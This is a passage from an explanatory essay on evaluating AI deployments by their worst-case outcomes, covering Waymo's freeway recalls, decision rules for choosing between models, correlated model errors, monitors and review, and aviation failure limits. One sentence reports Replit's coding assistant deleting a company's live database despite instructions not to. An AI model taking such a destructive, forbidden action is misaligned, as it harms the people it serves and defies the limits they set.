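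On November 11, the department barred Waymo from the state's freeways. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) quotes the department's finding of "an imminent hazard to public safety". The order applied only in California, but Waymo stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere, while continuing service on ordinary streets. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five affected areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

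Waymo then issued two recalls, one for cars that entered closed freeway lanes and the other for cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recalls covered all 4,488 vehicles. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) reports 11 entries into closed lanes. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* cites a lower count of 3,871 vehicles and a report that Waymo had already deployed an update for the problem with police signals.

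Waymo said that nobody had reported a collision or injury related to the closed lanes. Its crash rates exclude incidents without a collision and compare driving only on ordinary streets. A reader of the severity table would therefore have had no warning of a fault serious enough to stop freeway service nationwide.

The danger of the fault is hard to estimate. None of the 11 entries injured anyone, but if each had the same independent chance of doing so, that chance could be as high as 24% at 95% confidence. Waymo's safety page doesn't give its freeway mileage, so outsiders can't use it to calculate how often the cars enter closed lanes, and it has no human benchmark for the same mistake. These cases show that a fault can recur after a recall and affect the whole service, but they don't show that Waymo is more dangerous than human drivers on freeways.

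When driverless cars share a design, one crash can also end an entire programme. Teoh and colleagues cite two companies whose programmes shut down after a crash. An Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in 2018, and in 2023 a car from Cruise, then owned by General Motors, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

### Comparing driverless companies

Public data are rarely enough to rank driverless companies, on average or in the tail. American companies must report crashes to NHTSA, but no national rule requires them to report how far their cars drive. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. Teoh and colleagues could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because they found that other companies release little or no mileage data.

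The crash reports allow a comparison of the share of each company's crashes that were serious. The researchers judged that 35% of Cruise's crashes were, or might have been, serious enough to report to the police, against 18% of Waymo's. These figures include test drives with a person in the car. They don't show that Cruise had a higher rate of serious crashes per mile, because having more minor crashes lowers the share. Suppose two companies each have 10 serious crashes in 10 million miles, but one also has 10 minor crashes and the other has 90. The serious share is 50% for the first and 10% for the second, though their rates of serious crashes are the same.

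Differences in location also make the companies hard to compare. In driverless operation, 78% of Cruise's potentially reportable crashes were in San Francisco, compared with 39% of Waymo's. A fair comparison would need each company's mileage by city and month, which Teoh and colleagues want regulators to make companies report. Even with that information, a new company that had driven 10 million miles would be expected to have only about two serious-injury crashes at the human rate in Waymo's benchmark, far too few to rank it against another company on its worst outcomes.

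## Choosing which model to deploy

Model A scores 90 in 95% of cases and 20 in the rest, while Model B always scores 80. Their CVaRs are equal at a tail fraction of 35%. Which model a company should deploy depends on its decision rule, on whether failures happen one at a time or all at once, and on what happens after a failure.

### Five decision rules

The least controversial rule is to discard any model that another candidate second-order dominates, since no risk-averse evaluator would prefer it to that candidate. Here the rule eliminates neither model, because A has the better mean and B has the better tail.

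A stricter rule picks the highest mean among the models with an acceptable tail:

$$\max_M\; \operatorname{E}[X_M] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \operatorname{CVaR}_p(X_M) \ge c$$

*SHARP* proposes a filter of this kind for language models. Over the worst 10% of cases, A's CVaR is 55, so a limit of 50 selects A and a limit of 60 selects B. A limit of 85 rejects both, which may be the right decision. The rule is easy to explain and audit, but small estimation errors can change the decision when a model's CVaR is near the limit. In a test of 290 cases, chance alone would put A's estimated CVaR below 50 nearly 30% of the time. A careful evaluator would therefore apply the limit to the lower end of a confidence interval for the CVaR.

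The evaluator can instead trade the mean against the tail by choosing a weight $w$ between 0 and 1:

$$\max_M\; (1-w)\operatorname{E}[X_M] + w\operatorname{CVaR}_p(X_M)$$

B scores higher than A once $w$ exceeds about 0.21 with a 10% tail, or about 0.46 with a 20% tail. The RiSE-Drive planner weights the mean and the worst 20% equally when it compares trajectories. The same weighting would give A a score of 79.5 and B a score of 80.

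Someone who can't settle on a tail fraction can list a plausible set $P$ and minimise the largest regret, meaning the furthest a model falls behind the best candidate at any fraction in the set:

$$\min_M\; \max_{p \in P}\Big[\max_{M'} \operatorname{CVaR}_p(X_{M'}) - \operatorname{CVaR}_p(X_M)\Big]$$

B's largest regret is 6.5 points, at the mean. If the set of fractions runs from 25% to 100%, A's largest regret is 4 points, so A is the better choice. If it runs from 10% to 100%, A's largest regret is 25 points, so B is the better choice. The choice switches from A to B when the smallest fraction in the set falls below about 21%.

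Finally, the evaluator can report the crossover level and let the deployer decide. This suits a developer whose customers face different risks. The evaluator might write that B is better for anyone who cares mainly about the worst 35% of cases, or a smaller share, or who expects A to fail in more than one case in seven.

| Rule | Setting | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Discard dominated models | none | keeps both |
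| Mean with a tail limit | worst 10% must average at least 50 | A |
| Mean with a tail limit | worst 10% must average at least 60 | B |
| Weighted sum | worst 10%, $w$ = 0.1 | A |
| Weighted sum | worst 10%, $w$ = 0.5 | B |
| Smallest largest regret | tail fractions from 25% to 100% | A |
| Smallest largest regret | tail fractions from 10% to 100% | B |
| Report the crossover | 35% | deployer decides |

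People who agree on a tail fraction, such as the worst 10% of outcomes, can still choose different models. It is always safe to discard dominated models first, because the other rules never rank a dominated model above the one that dominates it.

### One use or a thousand

All these figures treat a single use as the unit of risk. A company that runs the model 1,000 times a day may care about the day's average instead. If A's failures are independent, that average has a standard deviation of

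$$\frac{15.3}{\sqrt{1000}} \approx 0.48$$

A's worst 1% of days would still average about 85, above B's 80. A would do worse than B on a given day only if it failed at least 143 times, when the expected number is 50, which will practically never happen. An evaluator can be very averse to bad days and still choose A.

If all 1,000 uses succeed or fail together, averaging over them does not reduce the risk. The company then has a 5% chance that the day's average will be 20, and the crossover level is 35% again.

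Real failures probably lie between these extremes. Suppose a shared fault, such as a bad software update, makes every use of A fail on 1% of days, and A otherwise fails independently in about 4% of cases. A's overall failure rate is still 5%, and only a fifth of its failures come from the shared fault. But the worst 1% of days average 20, and B has the better CVaR for tail fractions below about 10%. Waymo's recalls of its whole fleet show why a deployer can't assume that failures are independent.

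When many organisations use the same model, the relevant risk is their combined risk. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) recounts a 2021 result by Kleinberg and Raghavan that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each user and still lower overall welfare, because it makes their failures coincide. A regulator could therefore reasonably prefer a mixture of models even if every company prefers A.

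### Who bears the loss

A good daily average does little for a person who received one of the failures. If 1,000 people each use model A once, about 950 of them get 10 points more than they would from B, and the other 50 get 60 points less. The gains total 9,500 points and the losses 3,000. If points were money, the company could compensate the 50 people and still come out ahead, but it can't use other people's gains to make up for a missed cancer.

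The choice also depends on whether A fails the same people each time. If A's failures are random, everyone faces the same 5% risk, and many would accept it for a better result the rest of the time. But if A fails whenever the user has a particular accent, people with that accent get a result that scores 20 on every use.

Job applicants can face this problem even when employers use different models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. When 20 firms each picked a language model at random, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. Had the firms ranked people at random, only $0.75^{20}$, or 0.3%, would have got none. Comparing with that baseline exaggerates the harm, since accurate and independent firms would also agree to reject some unsuitable applicants. But an applicant whom the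 models wrongly reject has fewer second chances than the number of employers suggests.

Losses that people can undo should count for less. If a user can spot A's failures and redo the work with a total loss of 15 points, a failed task ends at 75 instead of 20, and the crossover level drops from 35% to 7.5%. Some agents' mistakes are much harder to reverse. Rabanser and colleagues cite a case in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite instructions not to.

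### The case for the mean

Expected-utility theorists can object to every rule here that uses CVaR. They think an evaluator who dislikes severe failures should give those failures a worse score and then take the ordinary mean. If a failure by A counts as $v$ points, A's mean is $85.5 + 0.05v$, which is below 80 when $v$ is less than −110. Two people who disagree about A and B may therefore differ only in how bad they think the failure is, and not in their attitude to risk.

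Once the scores reflect the full harm, using CVaR counts that harm a second time. If $v$ is −60, A's mean is 82.5, so A is better. But A's CVaR over the worst half of cases is 75, which ranks it below B. The ranking reverses because this CVaR gives failures twice the weight they have in the mean.

CVaR can also make a choice depend on events that have nothing to do with either model. On the original scores, A averages 83 over the worst 50% of cases and B averages 80. If there is also a 30% chance of a power cut that reduces the score to 0 whichever model is running, the averages over the worst 50% become 31.1 for A and 32 for B, so the order reverses. It's hard to see why a power cut that affects both models equally should change which one is preferred.

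Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz proved in *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (2018) that if $X$ has a higher mean than $Y$, there is some independent random quantity $Z$ for which $X + Z$ first-order dominates $Y + Z$. Someone who already faces enough unrelated risk of the right kind should therefore choose the higher mean, whatever their attitude to risk. In one of their examples, a bet wins $12 or loses $10 with equal probability. A background risk with a standard deviation of about $3,500 is enough to make taking the bet dominate refusing it. They compare this background risk to the risk of unemployment or of changes in house prices.

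They also proved that the mean is the only measure with three properties: it assigns the value 1 to a guaranteed outcome of 1, it respects first-order dominance, and it is additive across independent risks. Additivity is useful to a large organisation because separate teams can evaluate independent projects and sum the results. CVaR isn't additive across independent risks.

Both theorems have limits. The background risk must have heavy tails, be independent of the model's failures and be in the same units, so fluctuations in a hospital's income don't offset a patient's death. The uniqueness result covers only outcomes with no upper or lower bound. For scores between 0 and 100, the certainty equivalents of exponential utility also have the three properties and can be as risk-averse as the evaluator likes.

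Defenders of tail measures have three better replies. One is that nobody knows what value to assign to a failure. If it might be anything from −50 to −200, the mean can favour either model. A supporter of the mean would average over the possible values, but few deployers could defend the probabilities this requires. A limit on the tail at least makes the deployer's caution explicit.

Another reason to use CVaR is that the mix of cases may change after deployment. CVaR equals the mean under a worse mix of cases, so a risk-neutral evaluator who doubts that the test's mix will match deployment can use it without counting any harm twice, as long as the tail fraction reflects how far the mix might plausibly shift.

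The last reply concerns irreversible harm. If A's first failure ended a service that the company had planned to use 1,000 times, A would last 20 uses on average and earn about 1,730 points, while B would earn 80,000. The average score per use does not reflect this difference. The expected total over the life of the service is correctly higher for B without any tail measure, so the example supports averaging over the right unit rather than abandoning the mean.

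Extreme caution can lead to a poor choice. A model that scores 100 in 99% of cases and 79 in the rest ranks below Model B on the worst 1% of cases, by 79 to 80, although its mean is almost 20 points higher. Few people would knowingly choose Model B on those terms. Rejecting every candidate also carries risk, because people will keep using what they have now, which may fail more often. The mean is the better guide when the deployer knows the harms and the mix of cases well. When either is doubtful, a moderate tail measure is a sensible precaution, as long as the deployer has not already exaggerated the severity of failures in the scores.

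### Does selecting by CVaR pay off?

Cotet and Krawczuk (2025), in *Why Risk Matters for Protein Binder Design*, tested whether choosing by CVaR gives better results later. They studied Bayesian optimisation, in which a program predicts which protein variants will bind best to a target, a laboratory tests a batch, and the program uses the results to pick the next batch. They compared 72 versions of the program, combining six prediction models, four selection rules and three ways of encoding a protein.

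They simulated the laboratory with 11 datasets of existing measurements. Each program started with 96 tested variants and could test 384 more at an assumed $150 each, a budget of $57,600. They ran every program 20 times on each dataset with different random seeds. They then ranked the programs by the best binding score reached in each run, once using the mean and once using the CVaR for the worst 10% of runs.

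The two rankings differed far more than those for language models. Across all datasets, their Kendall correlation was 0.47, which implies that about 26% of pairs changed order. This share ranged from about 12% to 43% across individual datasets. Much of this could be noise, since the worst 10% of 20 runs is only two runs. On GB1, the most commonly used dataset, the same program came first on both the mean and the tail, so a laboratory choosing only the top program would not have faced a reversal.

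Cotet and Krawczuk then asked whether the program with the best CVaR reached a high binding score (the 99th percentile) more cheaply than the program with the best mean. They answered this in two ways:

| | First analysis | Out-of-bag analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Runs used to choose the programs | a resample of all 20 | 16 |
| Runs used to measure the cost | the same resample | the other 4 |
| Saving from choosing by CVaR | over 25%, up to $16,000 | not statistically significant |

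The savings in the first analysis are unreliable because the researchers used the same runs to choose the program and to measure its cost. A program that happened to avoid bad runs would be chosen because it looked safe, and the same luck would lower its measured cost. The researchers acknowledge this data leakage. When they measured costs only on runs they had not used to choose the program, they found no significant saving on average or in the worst case.

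This test of the claim is fair but weak, because the worst 10% of 16 runs is less than two runs, and four runs provide little information about rare, expensive campaigns. Trying every possible split adds no data. The result is therefore compatible with a real benefit, and the researchers say they would need many more seeds to settle the question. Ten times as many would put 20 runs in each tail, but would require 158,400 simulated campaigns instead of 15,840. Anyone who selects a model by its tail should at least copy the second design and check the winner on new data.

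### Changing the system around the model

Rather than deploy either model as it is, the company could let A decline doubtful tasks, send those tasks to B, have a person check the results, or limit the damage A can do.

Suppose a monitor flags 80% of the tasks A would fail and, by mistake, 10% of those A would do well. A declined task scores 60, because someone else has to do it. A human reviewer catches 80% of failures and raises their scores to 70, and 3 points are then subtracted from every task's score for the review. A damage limit, such as a cap on spending, raises the score of every failure from 20 to 60.

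| Arrangement | Mean | CVaR, worst 20% | CVaR, worst 5% | Crossover with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 86.5 | 72.5 | 20 | 35% |
| A declines flagged tasks | 85.3 | 66.3 | 52 | 48% |
| The same, with no false alarms | 88.1 | 80.5 | 52 | 19% |
| A sends flagged tasks to B | 88.0 | 79.8 | 68 | 21% |
| A with human review | 85.5 | 79.5 | 57 | 21% |
| A with a damage limit | 88.5 | 82.5 | 60 | 15% |
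| B alone | 80 | 80 | 80 | – |

*Higher is better in the first three columns of figures. B has the higher CVaR at tail fractions below the crossover.*

For an evaluator who looks at the worst 20% of results, B is better than A alone but worse than A with a damage limit. When the monitor raises false alarms, declining tasks improves the worst 5% of results but makes the worst 20% worse, because it turns so many good results into 60s. Sending the same tasks to B avoids this, and the combined system has a better mean than A alone and a better CVaR at every tail fraction above 1%. At 1% or less, the combined system and A alone tie because the monitor misses a fifth of A's failures.

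Routing and declining depend on knowing which tasks will fail. Rabanser and colleagues measured how well agents' stated confidence separates their successes from their failures. Recent models generally do better on this measure on τ-bench, the customer service benchmark, but not noticeably better on GAIA. The agents gave their confidence ratings after each task, so a company could use such a rating to hold back a bad answer, but not to stop a payment the agent had already made.

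A second model makes a poor backup if it fails on the same tasks. Kim and colleagues compared 71 language models on multiple-choice questions from the HELM leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. A company that looked for errors by checking where two models disagreed would miss most cases where both were wrong. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Models acting as judges also overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge accepts any wrong answer it would have given itself.

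In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 over 568 questions. Some correlation is unavoidable, because an event that surprises one good forecaster will usually surprise another, and the models had probably seen some of the answers in training. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more broadly that models may agree because some questions are easy and others hard, so how much of their agreement counts as excess depends on the baseline. This matters more for explaining the overlap than for choosing a model to deploy, because a backup that fails on the same hard questions gives little protection, whatever the reason.

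Human review can make an unreliable model useful. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a good assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. They say imperfect coding assistants have been widely adopted because programmers review their output. But the table uses an assumed catch rate of 80%, and reviewers who see few failures may stop checking carefully.

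Safeguards can change how the candidate models rank, so evaluators should compare the complete systems they might deploy. A model with frequent but obvious failures may do better with a monitor than one with rare failures that look like good answers.

### Failure targets in aviation and industry

Aircraft engineers work with explicit limits on bad outcomes. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), sets a lower acceptable probability for more severe failures. The last column of the table lists how long a system would have to run without such a failure to show, by testing alone, that it meets the limit.

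| Effect of the failure | Limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Minor: slightly smaller safety margins | about 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Major: possible injuries | about 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | about 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| Catastrophic: multiple deaths | about 1 in a billion | 3 billion |

This scheme is a tail limit with several steps. An aircraft that fails to meet the limit for catastrophic failures can't make up for it by flying more smoothly on average. In process industries, the strictest safety level is SIL 4, for which Rabanser and colleagues give a limit of 1 dangerous failure in 100,000. The official SIL 4 range for protective equipment that acts only on demand runs from that figure up to 1 in 10,000.

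Testing can't confirm the strictest of these limits for flight software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. They calculated that even with 10,000 copies running continuously, the first failure would take 114 years on average to appear. Finding and fixing bugs during testing doesn't help enough. For one experimental program, they estimated that it would take 340,000 years to find the last bug that had to be removed.

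Language models are easier to test in one respect, because a developer can run millions of prompts in parallel. About 300,000 independent prompts without a failure would show a rate below 1 in 100,000, if the prompts resembled real use and the grader missed nothing. But the scale of deployment makes the targets harder to meet. Angell and colleagues calculate that a system answering a million queries a day would have a one-in-a-million failure once a day on average. At two billion queries a day, a one-in-a-billion failure would happen about twice a day. A limit on failures per query therefore has to account for the number of queries.

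Forecasting can estimate a model's risk over more queries than were tested. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each test query produces a harmful answer, then extrapolate from the ten riskiest queries. They use a power law in which each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the logarithm of the highest probability by a constant. For example, if the riskiest of 100 queries has a probability of $10^{-6}$ and the riskiest of 1,000 has $10^{-4}$, the exponent has shrunk by a third. Shrinking it by a third twice more gives a forecast of about $10^{-1.8}$, or 1 in 60, for the riskiest of 100,000.

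Of the misuse forecasts that extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is impressive for such a long extrapolation, but an error of that size could still mean mistaking a risk of 1 in 10,000 for 1 in 100,000. The method also assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution.

Aviation engineers don't rely on testing alone either. The FAA accepts that exhaustive tests of complex systems may be impossible, and it allows manufacturers to use development assurance instead, checking requirements, design and implementation with a rigour that matches the severity of a failure. It also requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, so a catastrophe takes at least two, and engineers can multiply their probabilities. In one of the FAA's examples, a hidden fault is present 1 time in 1,000 and a second fault occurs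 once in a million flight hours, so the combination meets the one-in-a-billion limit. The FAA doesn't consider it feasible to put a number on crew or maintenance errors, so it asks whether people will notice the warning and can reasonably be expected to respond in time. A company that relies on human reviewers could ask the same questions about them.

The same design could make Model A acceptable even where its own failure rate is far too high. If a separate barrier stops all but 1 in 10,000 of its failures, harm occurs in 1 use in 200,000. That calculation holds only if the causes of the model's failures don't also weaken the barrier. Butler and Finelli warned against assuming that separately written programs fail independently. Language models share errors, so there is the same reason to doubt that a second model would work as the barrier. A fixed spending limit in ordinary software is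 a better candidate, because a prompt that confuses the model won't change the limit.
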